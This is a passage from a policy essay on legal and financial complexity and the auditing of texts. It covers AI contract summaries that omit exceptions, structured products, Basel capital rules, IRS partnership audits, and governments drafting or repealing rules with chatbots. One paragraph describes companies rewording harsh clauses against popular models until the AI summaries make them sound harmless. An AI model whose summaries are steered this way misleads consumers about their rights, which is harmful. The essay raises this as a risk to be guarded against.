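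Some of it wasn't. When GPT-4 simplified the *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause, it left out the customer's right to complain to government agencies. Netflix's terms said payments were non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law", but the simplified version said Netflix could not give refunds at all. A customer in a country that guarantees refunds might believe this and never ask for one. In another test, Arbel and Becher listed eleven traps in Spotify's terms. ChatGPT and Claude each caught most of them but missed different ones. (The computer-generated summary has an omission of its own, since it never mentions Becher.)

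Many of these mistakes involve a missing exception or condition. *Legal document summarization*, a review of the field, describes one possible cause. A single sentence in a court's judgment may contain a general rule, an exception and a remedy, and software that handles whole sentences as units can lose one of them and still produce fluent text. Legal writers' habit of putting conditions mid-sentence may therefore cause problems for machines as well as people.

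### How accurate is accurate enough

Arbel and Becher conclude that machine readers can't replace a lawyer but are already useful for everyday contracts, which customers would otherwise not read at all. That comparison is right for a streaming subscription, but a trained official would otherwise read at least part of a bank regulation or a bill, so a machine reader has to meet a higher standard there.

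The models in this test are several generations old. Some could not read long contracts all at once, so the researchers split them into pieces. Current models can read a whole contract at once and almost certainly make far fewer mistakes. But the longer the text, the more accurate a model must be on each condition to get them all right. If a model reports each condition correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 82 percent chance of getting a contract with 200 conditions entirely right. In a body of regulation with 10,000 conditions, it would make about ten mistakes, and nobody would know where they were.

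A person who reads only the summary can't notice a missing exception. Comparing summaries from two models would help when they miss different things, as they did with Spotify's terms, but not when they miss the same things. People may also stop checking once mistakes become rare, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when it was told to expect few errors.

Some texts have no single correct reading. If asked what the fine is under the tangled dog law, a good machine reader would explain that it could be £20 or £10. A machine reader that confidently answered £20 would be easier to use, but it would hide a fault that the council ought to fix. In a useful test of machine readers, researchers would include questions like this, plant a few errors in the answers, and record how often people caught them.

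### Drafters and judges respond

Companies would change their contracts once customers had machine readers. Like the suppliers in the attention model, they could write longer ones until customers had lost much of the time they saved. Arbel and Becher also warn that sophisticated parties could exploit the models directly. For example, a company could test hundreds of versions of a harsh clause on the most popular models in an afternoon, rewording it until their summaries made it sound harmless. Customers would see only the final version.

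They also warn that judges and policymakers might relax too early. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an unfair term partly because the customer could not realistically have found or understood it. That argument weakens once anyone can ask a phone what a contract means. A court might then hold customers to terms that the machine's explanation left out, or accept the machine's simplified wording in place of the contract's own. The Hamburg court that Ohm describes has already reasoned similarly about a website's terms of service.

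## Finance and tax cases from before AI

The fifth step is that unaudited texts drift from what people would approve and people lose the power to correct them. Short experiments can't test this, but finance and tax offer decades of evidence. Investors, bank supervisors and tax inspectors lost track of things other people had built, and they have regained control to very different degrees.

### High rates with conditions attached

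Banks sell households investments called retail structured products, whose return depends on a formula. For example, a hypothetical one-year product tied to a company's share price pays 8 percent interest and returns the buyer's money in full unless the share ends the year more than 40 percent below its starting price. In that case, the buyer loses the same percentage as the share. A second version pays 10 percent, but the protection ends if the share is more than 40 percent down on any day of the year. If share prices moved at random with no trend, buyers would be about twice as likely to lose their protection under the second version. Apart from its higher advertised rate, the riskier version's description differs by only a few words.

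Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, analysed the text of the formulas for 55,000 such products that banks issued in Europe from 2002 to 2010. They measured each product's complexity, its risk and its headline rate, which is the return in the best case. The gap between headline rates and market interest rates widened as market rates fell. Their 2016 working paper, *Catering to investors through product complexity*, reports that complexity increased over the period and risky products became more common. More complex products offered higher headline rates, carried more risk and seemed to earn the banks more. According to their 2015 draft, these products also exposed investors more often to losing their whole investment.

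A higher rate can be fair compensation for more risk. The banks' higher profits are more suspicious, because buyers who understood the formulas could have shopped around for a better price. But the products earned a positive return on average, before adjustment for risk, so many households probably never learned what they had agreed to.

Regulators have mostly responded by requiring more disclosure. LexiFi, a software company in this market, objects that more information may overload buyers. A program that reads the product's formula could help more, because the formula is short and exact. Running the formula on thousands of possible price histories would show the buyer how often the product would lose money, although the result would depend on the assumptions made about prices.

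### Top-rated securities that defaulted

Professional investors also misjudged complex products, even though they could pay analysts and lawyers to read them. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, many bought securities that entitled them to payments from pools of home loans. *Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2019) found that these products had become much more complex in the years before the crisis, and that securities from complex deals defaulted more and earned less. Among securities with the top rating, AAA, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with an 18 percent higher default rate (for example, from 100 to about 118 defaults per 1,000 securities).

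Investors didn't get a higher yield on the complex securities, which suggests that they didn't see the extra risk. In an early version of the study, Valkanov and Ghent (2014) measured complexity from the documents that set out each deal's terms and found that rating agencies had been more lenient with complex deals. Investors who relied on ratings therefore got the least reliable help with the deals that were hardest to read.

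These correlations don't show that complexity caused the defaults. Sellers with poor loans may have chosen complex structures to hide them. Even if they did, complexity was a warning sign that investors could have used to demand a higher yield. Most investors found out what they had bought only when borrowers stopped paying.

The best-known example is Abacus, a deal arranged by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. As Arora and colleagues recount, the American securities regulator alleged in 2010 that Goldman had worked with Paulson, an investor betting that the market would fall, to select particularly bad mortgages. Two European banks, ABN Amro and IKB, bought parts of the deal without knowing this and lost almost $1 billion within a few months. Goldman later paid $550 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

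Arora and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a seller can rig a portfolio so that nobody can feasibly detect it, but the Abacus deal was simpler. According to the regulator, the one fact the buyers lacked was who had helped choose the mortgages. Goldman could have disclosed it in one sentence. A machine reader would not have found it in the documents because they left it out. It came to light through a regulator with the power to demand internal records.

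### Financial products designed with AI

It is still conjecture that AI will design financial products too complex for buyers to understand. People designed the products in all these studies, and were already producing them quickly. The 55,000 European products average about 24 per working day. Cheaper design might therefore change less in this market than in law.

AI could make more difference by tailoring a product to each buyer. If every customer had a different contract, customers couldn't compare prices, and a regulator who had checked one contract would know little about the next. To test this, researchers would need to know which products AI had helped design, and compare how their buyers fared with people who bought similar products designed without it.

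### From 30 pages to 616

Governments responded to the financial crisis with much longer rules. Two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros, argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that this was a mistake. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They thought bank supervisors might also do better with a few simple rules, because nobody has enough data on financial crises to fine-tune complicated rules.

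Basel I was 30 pages long. Its successors, Basel II in 2004 and Basel III in 2010, were 347 and 616 pages. American legislation grew even more. The main banking law after the crash of 1929, the Glass-Steagall Act, was 37 pages long, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was 848. By July 2012, agencies had added 8,843 pages of rules to carry out Dodd-Frank, and two-thirds of the required rules were still to come.

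Page counts understate the change, because regulators also began letting banks use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed. The bank in the earlier Basel I example needed $8 million of capital, half of it for its $50 million in company loans. If its own model gave company loans a risk weight of 60 percent instead of 100, the bank would need only $6.4 million. A supervisor who doubted this would have to check the model. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital requirement had grown from fewer than ten to several million, and that many of the models used only 20 to 30 years of data, which covers barely one full cycle of boom and crisis.

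Financial supervision fell behind despite extensive hiring. Britain had one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 by 2011. Haldane and Madouros say that none of the world's regulators foresaw the financial crisis, and recommend having fewer supervisors with much more experience, since rapid hiring can lower average experience.

They also tested whether the detailed rules had measured risk well. In their sample of about 100 banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 failed or needed government intervention during the crisis. The 37 had started with about the same risk-weighted capital ratios as the survivors. The simpler leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights, would have given a better warning, because it was 1.2 percentage points lower on average at those 37 banks.

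### Simple rules are easier to game

The usual reply is that banks can get around a simple rule more easily. Suppose the bank in the example sold its $40 million of government bonds and lent the money to companies, which pay more interest. Its leverage ratio would stay at 4.2 percent, because it would still have $8 million of capital and $190 million of assets. But under Basel I's risk weights, it would need $11.2 million of capital. A bank that faced only a leverage limit would therefore have good reason to switch.

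Haldane and Madouros accept this objection and add that it was why regulators originally wanted risk-sensitive rules. Basel I had a milder form of the same weakness. It gave all company loans the same risk weight, so a bank could lend to riskier companies without needing more capital.

The second test partly supports the objection. Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, risk-weighted capital predicted failure but the leverage ratio didn't reliably do so. One explanation is that these banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets. Another is that small banks have simpler risks, which detailed rules can measure well. The test can't distinguish the two, but it makes the result for large banks a less convincing guide to policy. There was no international leverage limit before the crisis, and many of those large banks had little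 reason to manage their leverage ratio. The ratio may have predicted their failures well partly because it wasn't yet a target.

Haldane and Madouros proposed giving the two measures equal weight, so that a bank that got around one would still be constrained by the other. They also wanted other countries to repeat a British exercise from 2009, in which the regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio. This is a good way to audit a model that is too complicated to read, because the supervisor can start by asking why two banks gave very different answers for identical loans.

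Regulators took up part of the case for simplicity. Basel III added a leverage limit, though only as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules. In July 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, published *The regulatory framework*, a discussion paper on balancing simplicity against sensitivity to risk. According to GlobalCapital's *Basel Committee looks into simplifying regulation*, the options included making simplicity an explicit objective and stopping banks from using their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets. The committee's 2017 revisions kept many of those models but limited how far they could reduce a bank's required capital. This gave supervisors back some control without requiring them to understand every model, but the complicated rules remained.

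### Partnerships with twenty layers

American tax inspectors deal with complex structures as well as complex texts. A partnership generally pays no income tax but reports each partner's share of the profit, and the partners pay the tax. A partner can be another partnership, which passes its share on to its own partners, so an inspector may have to trace the profit through many layers of partnerships to find out who owes tax.

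In some partnership structures, income loops back to a partnership it has already passed through. In an invented example, partnership A earns $100 from customers and passes half its income to Ann and half to partnership B. B passes half its income to Bob and half back to A. An inspector following the money would see $50 go to B, $25 return to A, $12.50 go to B again, and so on without end. Solving two equations shows that A's income is $133.33 and B's is $66.67, so together they report $200, although customers paid only $100. Ann ends up with $66.67 and Bob with $33.33. The calculation is easy with two partnerships, but much harder when there are thousands and some use different tax years.

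The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had trouble tracing income through such layers (GAO 2014). GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) defines a large partnership as one with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners. There were 20,052 in 2019, nearly seven times as many as in 2002. The number with 20 or more layers rose from 36 to more than 6,000, almost a third of the total. The average number of partners, counting all layers, jumped from about 56,000 in 2011 to 530,000 in 2012, and one new circular structure contributed heavily to that increase.

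### Too few auditors or too many layers

The IRS audits very few of these partnerships, and officials blamed budget cuts for the decline.

| | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large partnerships filing returns | 7,865 | 20,052 |
| Large partnerships audited | 109 | 54 |
| Audit rate | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| IRS examination and collection staff, all taxpayers | 42,334 | 29,701 |

If the IRS had still done 109 audits in 2019, growth in the number of partnerships would by itself have cut the audit rate to about 0.5 percent. If audits had fallen only in proportion to staff, the IRS would have done 76. It did fewer partly because it chose to assign staff to other work, such as auditing wealthy individuals. These factors would have lowered the audit rate even if partnerships had become no harder to understand.

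The audit results are better evidence that complexity matters. From 2010 to 2018, about 81 percent of large partnership audits ended with no change to the return, more than double the rate for large corporations. The IRS audited both under the same budget cuts, so a general shortage of staff can't fully explain the difference. An audit that changes nothing may mean that the partnership obeyed the law, that the IRS picked the wrong return, or that the inspector ran out of time. On average, an audit ended 1,090 days after the partnership filed its return, just short of the usual three-year legal limit. Inspectors spent an average of 345 hours, about nine working weeks, auditing each partnership, and these structures can have hundreds of thousands of partners.

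Hess, Black and colleagues (2025), in *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures*, measured complexity directly by using tax records to map the ownership of nearly all American partnerships from 2013 to 2015. They then compared the results of IRS audits of simple and complex partnerships. Complex partnerships were 4 percent less likely than simple ones to have to pay more tax, but those that did owed larger amounts. Each dollar spent auditing a complex partnership produced about $20 in additional tax, twice the return on simple partnerships and eight times an earlier estimate for corporations.

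This suggests that inspectors could understand most complex partnership returns but don't read them, since they find a good deal of unpaid tax when they look. Audits of complex partnerships were more likely both to end quickly with no extra tax and to run very long and lead to larger bills. But the average complex partnership in this study had only two layers of ownership. When the IRS changed the income reported by the much larger partnerships GAO studied, the average change was a reduction of $264,000. That figure doesn't show how much tax the partners gained or lost, but it gives no sign that inspectors had mastered the biggest structures.

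The IRS left some problems uncorrected even after finding them. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, describes letters that the IRS sent to 483 large partnerships in October 2023 because of discrepancies in their balance sheets. The IRS got no reply from 163 and rejected the explanations of another 182. In April 2024 it decided not to examine any of them, because it lacked the staff and the legal deadline was too close. It had used up much of the time on two rounds of review, which it had planned to run at the same time but ran one after the other.

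### New law, new money and an AI model

Congress made these audits simpler in 2015. The IRS used to have to apply any correction to the individual partners, but it can now usually collect the tax from the partnership itself. The partnership must also have one representative with authority to deal with the IRS. Officials told GAO that this had reduced their work. By March 2023, however, the IRS had closed only 28 of its 58 audits of large partnerships' 2018 returns, too few to show how much time the change saved. Partnerships can still choose to pass corrections on to their partners, and the law did not limit the number of layers.

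In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $45.6 billion for enforcement, and the agency made large partnerships a priority. Kiplinger's *The IRS is Pursuing Partnerships and Their Owners* reports that the IRS began 2,285 partnership audits of all sizes in 2024, against a goal of 4,074, partly because new staff took a long time to train. By February 2026 Congress had taken back $41.8 billion of the enforcement money. The IRS programme for partnerships and similar businesses lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees during 2025.

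The latest figures cover a broader group, partnerships with at least $10 million in assets. TIGTA reports that their number rose from 140,577 in 2011 to 334,686 in 2023, while the audit rate fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent. That implies audits fell from about 3,800 to fewer than 340, although the IRS can still open some for 2023. For this group, the drop in audits lowered the rate more than the growth in partnerships did.

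Inspectors can no longer tell who owes tax in many of these structures, but Congress still has the power to act. It changed the law after GAO pointed out the problem, paid for more inspectors and then withdrew most of the money. Complexity made each audit more expensive, and legislators chose not to keep paying. For citizens, the result may be much the same as if Congress had lost its power to act, but a later Congress could reverse that choice.

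In 2023 the IRS also used an AI model to assess 282,884 partnership returns for 2021 and help choose which to audit. Human specialists reviewed the candidates, and the IRS selected 82. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of these audits, 33 of them with no change to the return. These early results are poor, but the most complicated audits take longest and may still bring in large sums. The model is also an older kind of system that scores returns for risk, so the results are weak evidence of whether a current AI model could trace income through twenty layers.

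GAO had criticized the design before the results came in. The IRS based the model's risk factors on experts' judgement and hadn't tested them against the outcomes of real audits. Few outcomes were available because it had audited so few large partnerships. It has since had specialists check a random sample of returns that the model had rated safe, which could reveal risks the experts had missed. By early 2026, GAO was still waiting for the IRS to give its staff a usable definition of a large, complex partnership. A preliminary attempt had put about 300,000 partnerships in one category of complex partnerships, far too many to audit. In February the IRS said it was still collecting data to judge how well the model worked.

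## Governments that draft and repeal rules with AI

People wrote all the formulas, rules and partnership agreements in the finance and tax cases. Since 2023, some officials have let AI write the text of laws, and a few governments have used it to choose old rules for repeal. Most of the evidence comes from journalism and testimony to legislatures, so it shows how mistakes got through in particular places but not how common such mistakes are.

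### One official's chatbot history

The most detailed record comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. In autumn 2026 the journalist Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions they had used in making law. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, gave him his whole ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, or about 56 a month. According to *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026), which presents Hsieh's findings, Spell often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. He used a free account, which limits access to the strongest models.

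In December 2025 Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found rules that DeKalb, another Georgia county, was considering, and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT had written or edited most of the ordinance that the city council passed 3–0 eleven weeks later. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it.

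The ordinance would have restricted major data centres to industrial land, generally kept them 500 feet from residential zones, required closed-loop cooling and limited noise, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). It also contained mistakes. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that it relied on a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have, and that the city's water superintendent didn't recognize one of its fees and called another a mistake.

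Other texts took less time. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarizes Hsieh's findings, describes an anti-discrimination policy that ChatGPT wrote from one prompt. The city adopted it four days later, changing only the contact details. A policy on pregnant workers took about 15 seconds to generate. Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city will use a draft as written if it needs no editing.

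Both statements could be true. A routine policy that follows federal law may need no changes except a phone number, so the lack of edits doesn't prove that nobody read it. The mistakes in the data centre ordinance are better evidence of poor review. Anyone checking it against the city's zoning code should have noticed that it named a district the code doesn't contain, and the city employed someone who could have corrected the fees. The ordinance dealt with one kind of building and the city had eleven weeks to check it, so the city could have understood it but read it badly or not at all.

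AI drafting also lets a law reach a vote without anyone having worked through it. Somebody used to have to write a city's ordinance, and that person had to think about at least some of the clauses. Officials could always copy another county's rules without much thought, but they still had to change the names and fees by hand. ChatGPT can now adapt the rules for them.

### How Kingsland undid its ordinance

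The ordinance ran into trouble when developers asked the city to rezone and annex about 680 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Residents objected, and the commander of a nearby submarine base made what The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) calls an unusual plea. The companies withdrew the rezoning request. People also wanted to know why the city had held no public hearing on the ordinance. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell, while drafting replies, asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

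By early May the city had conceded that the ordinance needed more work. Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight," and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The council later rescinded it.

AI probably didn't cause the missing hearing. Jones County, also in Georgia, passed its own data centre rules in September 2025 and rescinded them seven weeks later because it had not given residents proper notice, according to GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers* (2025). The rules Kingsland adopted were a version of a DeKalb proposal that Spell had copied. DeKalb's commissioners debated data centre rules for about a year and then unanimously rejected them, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

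Kingsland's residents got the ordinance reconsidered months before Hsieh's records request revealed ChatGPT's role in drafting it. They could do this without knowing about ChatGPT or reading the clauses on water fees, because a proposal to build on 680 acres is easy to notice. This counts against the fifth step, in which people lose the power to correct what they haven't audited. But a flaw in the anti-discrimination policy, such as a wrong deadline for complaints, might go unnoticed until someone tried to file one.

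Kingsland may not be typical. An official who hands over three years of chatbot sessions may be more careless than others, or simply more open. There are signs of similar habits elsewhere. In September 2026 a commissioner in Fulton County accused colleagues of relying on AI to draft major county policy, and wanted rules on its use, according to DiRienzo (2026), in *Should officials use AI to write laws?*

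The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer record at least one edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI-drafted document. This would identify who was responsible, but a hurried reviewer could meet the requirement with a trivial edit, without checking the content. Kingsland would have benefited more from asking the water superintendent to confirm the fees and a planner to confirm the zoning districts. Software could help the planner by listing every district in the draft and searching for each one in the city's code.

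### From a water meter to a national plan

The first AI-written law known to have passed is from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023, city councilman Ramiro Rosário wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and submitted the result to his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them ChatGPT had written it. They passed it unanimously.

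*AI-Generated Law* approves of Rosário's use of AI but argues that he should have disclosed it before the vote. Schneier on Security doubts that disclosure would have changed the result. Disclosure might not have done much to help people understand the law either, since it dealt with a single charge that any member could understand. Disclosure is more useful when a text is long or borrows from another place's law, because it warns readers that the author may not be able to explain every clause.

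The United Arab Emirates' plan for faster lawmaking, announced in April 2025, is much larger, though the promised 70 percent speedup is a target, not a measured result. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law, based on data from the courts and public administration. *AI-Generated Law* focuses less on mistakes than on power, because the country's hereditary rulers could use AI to spell out what they want in every special case. Frequent updates would also make it harder for people to learn the rules from how officials treated earlier cases. A country that doesn't directly elect its legislators also has fewer people outside the government with both a reason to read a draft and the power to block it.

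In the same January 2026 report, ProPublica said that the US Transportation Department, which had set a 20-minute target for drafts, had already used AI to help draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. It also described a demonstration in which the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones, and wanted "good enough".

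American agencies usually must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Airlines, unions and safety groups will therefore read a draft aviation rule closely, whether or not AI wrote it. This is a much better safeguard than Kingsland had, but it depends on outsiders having enough time to read the drafts and officials taking their comments seriously. If the department issued ten times as many drafts, large airlines could hire more lawyers, but a small passengers' group might have to choose which drafts to read.

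### The House drafting lawyers

The Office of the Legislative Counsel provides professional drafters to members of the US House of Representatives. It prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023–24, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). That is about three drafts every two working days for each of its 68 attorneys. Burke, who heads the office, didn't attribute the workload to AI, and it had been growing for years.

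An anonymous adviser to the office, not one of the drafting lawyers, claimed that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write. Stan (2026) notes in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that Politico also interviewed other people who know the office well, eight current and former officials in all. Politico did not publish timings. If the adviser is right, AI-drafted bills are much harder to fix than drafts of the office tasks in OpenAI's tests, where reviewing a draft took about a quarter as long as writing one.

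A likely reason is that the hardest part of drafting a bill comes before the writing. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI would miss the difference between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Suppose a member of Congress wants to give families $1,000. A $1,000 deduction saves a family taxed at 12 percent only $120. An ordinary credit saves the family the full $1,000 if it owes that much tax, but nothing if it owes none. A grant would help the family in either case, but someone has to fund and run the programme. A chatbot can pick any of these and write it up fluently. The lawyer then has to find out what the member wanted, and may have to replace nearly every clause.

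House drafters used to settle policy questions before writing a bill. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of tax law for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices before he wrote anything. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require finished legislative language before it would consider a bill. Committees also lost staff, and more of the people involved in writing tax law were partisans. The post argues that AI continues this long decline in expertise. It also suggests that AI could reverse some of the decline if staff used it to talk through the policy before asking for a bill. Such a conversation could easily establish whether the member meant a credit or a grant.

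Reviewing bad drafts also takes time that experienced lawyers need for teaching. Burke described a "training bottleneck" in which the attorneys who know an area of law best also have to train the new ones. Between 2018 and April 2025, the share of attorneys with at least 30 years of service fell from 19 to 9 percent. He also said the heavy workload left too little time to teach congressional staff how to understand legislation. If AI drafts add to that workload, fewer people will be able to check bills later.

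### Bills that skip the lawyers

In April 2025 Burke told a House subcommittee that the office had recently started its first "formatting only" service, which lets someone who already has a text get it put into the proper form without legal review. This leaves the lawyers more time for members who want their advice. It also means that a bill written by a chatbot can enter the House looking just like one that an expert spent weeks on.

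Committees still have to consider the bill, and most bills never become law. Amendments to a bill that is certain to pass are riskier. The annual defence bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the House agreed to 338 of them, which brought the bill to 1,484 pages. Few members can read that many amendments in the time available, so many will depend on the summaries.

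In the summer of 2026, the summary of one defence amendment began with garbled text that included the words "Claude responded", because a member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff had pasted in a chatbot's answer without editing it. Luna said that most staff use AI, and she had broken no rule. A Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), found that House guidance lets AI help write a bill but not finalize one. Most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined someone for breaking them.

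Luna's summary did little harm because the mistake was obvious. A fluent summary that left out an important exception would have been worse. GPT-4 made that kind of mistake when it left a customer's right to complain out of its summary of an arbitration clause.

The Congressional Research Service, which summarizes bills for Congress, has also tested AI to reduce a backlog of summaries. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Some of the rest may have fallen short on style or completeness without misstating the bill. The service has asked for $1.6 million to hire AI staff and obtain a specialized model, which may do much better. For now, the test suggests that members should be careful with AI summaries that nobody has checked.

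AI may help more with narrower tasks. Schneier on Security describes a House project to use AI to work out how a new bill relates to existing law. The essay also suggests using AI to look for inconsistencies. If an insurance bill lists the same types of disaster in twenty places and leaves one out of the twenty-first, a model can flag the gap and a person can check it in seconds. Such slips matter. In 2015, more than seven million Americans nearly lost their help with health insurance because of four words in the roughly 900-page Affordable Care Act, which people had written without AI. The Supreme Court ruled that the help could continue.

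### Using AI to find rules to remove

Some governments have used AI to shorten the law. San Francisco's municipal code requires city departments to write hundreds of reports, and by 2025 nobody had a reliable list of them. A keyword search for "report" would return many irrelevant passages and miss a duty to "inform the board each year". Researchers at Stanford's RegLab built a tool that uses a language model to judge whether each provision of the code fits a description. It found roughly 500 reporting duties. City Attorney David Chiu's lawyers reviewed the results with the departments, and he proposed deleting or simplifying more than a third of the duties, including one concerning newspaper racks that the city no longer had.

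This was a good task for AI. A lawyer can read a provision to confirm that it requires a report, and the department that writes the report usually knows whether anyone uses it. If the tool misses a duty, the city keeps producing an unnecessary report, as it did before. City legislators still had to vote on Chiu's proposal.

Ohio began using an AI tool to revise its administrative code earlier, in 2020, and reported much larger cuts. Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, later credited the project with removing 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. One person could read that much in about four working weeks, so officials could have checked every word before repealing it. But Husted was promoting his own project, and the total doesn't show how many of the words had any effect. A commenter on *AI-Generated Law* complained that nobody had verified the claim. Husted, now a US senator,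 has proposed doing the same with federal law.

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025. The tool was to look for rules that conflicted with statutes, duplicated each other or used more words than they needed. By then Virginia had cut or simplified more than a quarter of its regulatory requirements through a programme that began in 2022 and relied on agency staff, so AI doesn't account for most of the state's progress. Virginia's experience suggests that governments can cut or simplify a good deal of regulation without AI if officials have a target and someone checks whether they meet it, much as German ministries did in the 2000s.

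The most ambitious plan came from the federal Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending and regulation. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the department had built an AI tool to sort through about 200,000 federal rules. According to an estimate in an internal presentation, the government could eliminate half of them because the law no longer required them. The housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in less than two weeks. An employee told the Post that the tool made mistakes, and in several places wrongly indicated that the people who wrote the regulations had misunderstood the law.

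That figure of 100,000 rules was a forecast of what agencies might repeal, not a count of actual repeals. It was also based on whether a statute requires each rule, which has little to do with whether the rule is useful. For example, a statute may allow an agency to issue a safety rule without requiring it to.

### Whether shorter law is simpler

Removing words makes a law quicker to read, but its complexity also depends on how its provisions affect one another. The tangled version of the dog law has four sections of 11 words each, so a tool that measured success by word count would score the repeal of any one section the same, as a cut of a quarter. Repealing section 3, the fine, would also remove two of the five cross-references without requiring changes to any other section. But repealing section 2, which sets the price, would leave the other three sections referring to a price that no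 longer existed.

San Francisco's reports are probably more like the fine. Few other rules depend on a report that nobody reads, so the city can safely remove it, but that won't simplify much of the code. Departments would still save time, which they could spend checking something more important. Removing obsolete text also helps anyone searching for the rules that still apply.

Simplifying a tax credit and a housing subsidy that affect each other would be much more valuable and much harder. The best solution might be a single definition of income for both, which could add words to the law at first. AI could find every definition of income in a state's laws and calculate how a shared definition would change payments to thousands of hypothetical families. But some real families would lose money, and legislators would have to decide which ones.

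Ohio's code would be a good test of whether AI pruning reduces complexity. Researchers could count the cross-references before and after 2020, as Coupette and colleagues did for federal law, and compare the trend with similar states that didn't use AI. They could also ask lawyers to answer practical questions using the old and new versions, and see whether they reached correct answers faster with the new one.

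### Checking a repeal

One sentence can repeal a 50-page rule, but checking the repeal's effect can be slow, because someone has to read the 50 pages and find out what else depends on them. Some of that work is easier than checking new text, because officials who have applied the rule for years can often explain what it does. But old rules can also have effects that nobody remembers, because everyone adjusted to them long ago.

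American law requires an agency to give reasons when it repeals a rule, as it does when it issues one. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars without adequately explaining why. AI can draft these explanations as well as the rules, so a court may be given a plausible explanation for a decision that no official has thought through.

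A lawyer who spent one hour on each of the 100,000 federal rules would need more than 50 working years. Five hundred lawyers could finish in about five weeks. An hour is too little for a difficult rule on aircraft or medicines, but it would be enough to identify many of the rules that needed longer. So even in a repeal on this scale, people could read every rule first, unless officials set deadlines that were too short.

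Mistaken repeals can also be harder to notice than mistaken rules. Kingsland's residents objected to a development they could see on a map. If an agency wrongly repeals a bridge inspection requirement, nothing happens at first, and the agency seems to have saved money. The inspectors may have found other jobs by the time a bridge fails.

Governments could borrow Kingsland's idea of a temporary suspension. They could publish a list of the rules they intended to repeal, then suspend the low-risk ones for a year before deciding whether to repeal them. Anyone who relied on a suspended rule would have time to object. A year would be too short for rules on bridge inspections, and an engineer would need to read those rules first.
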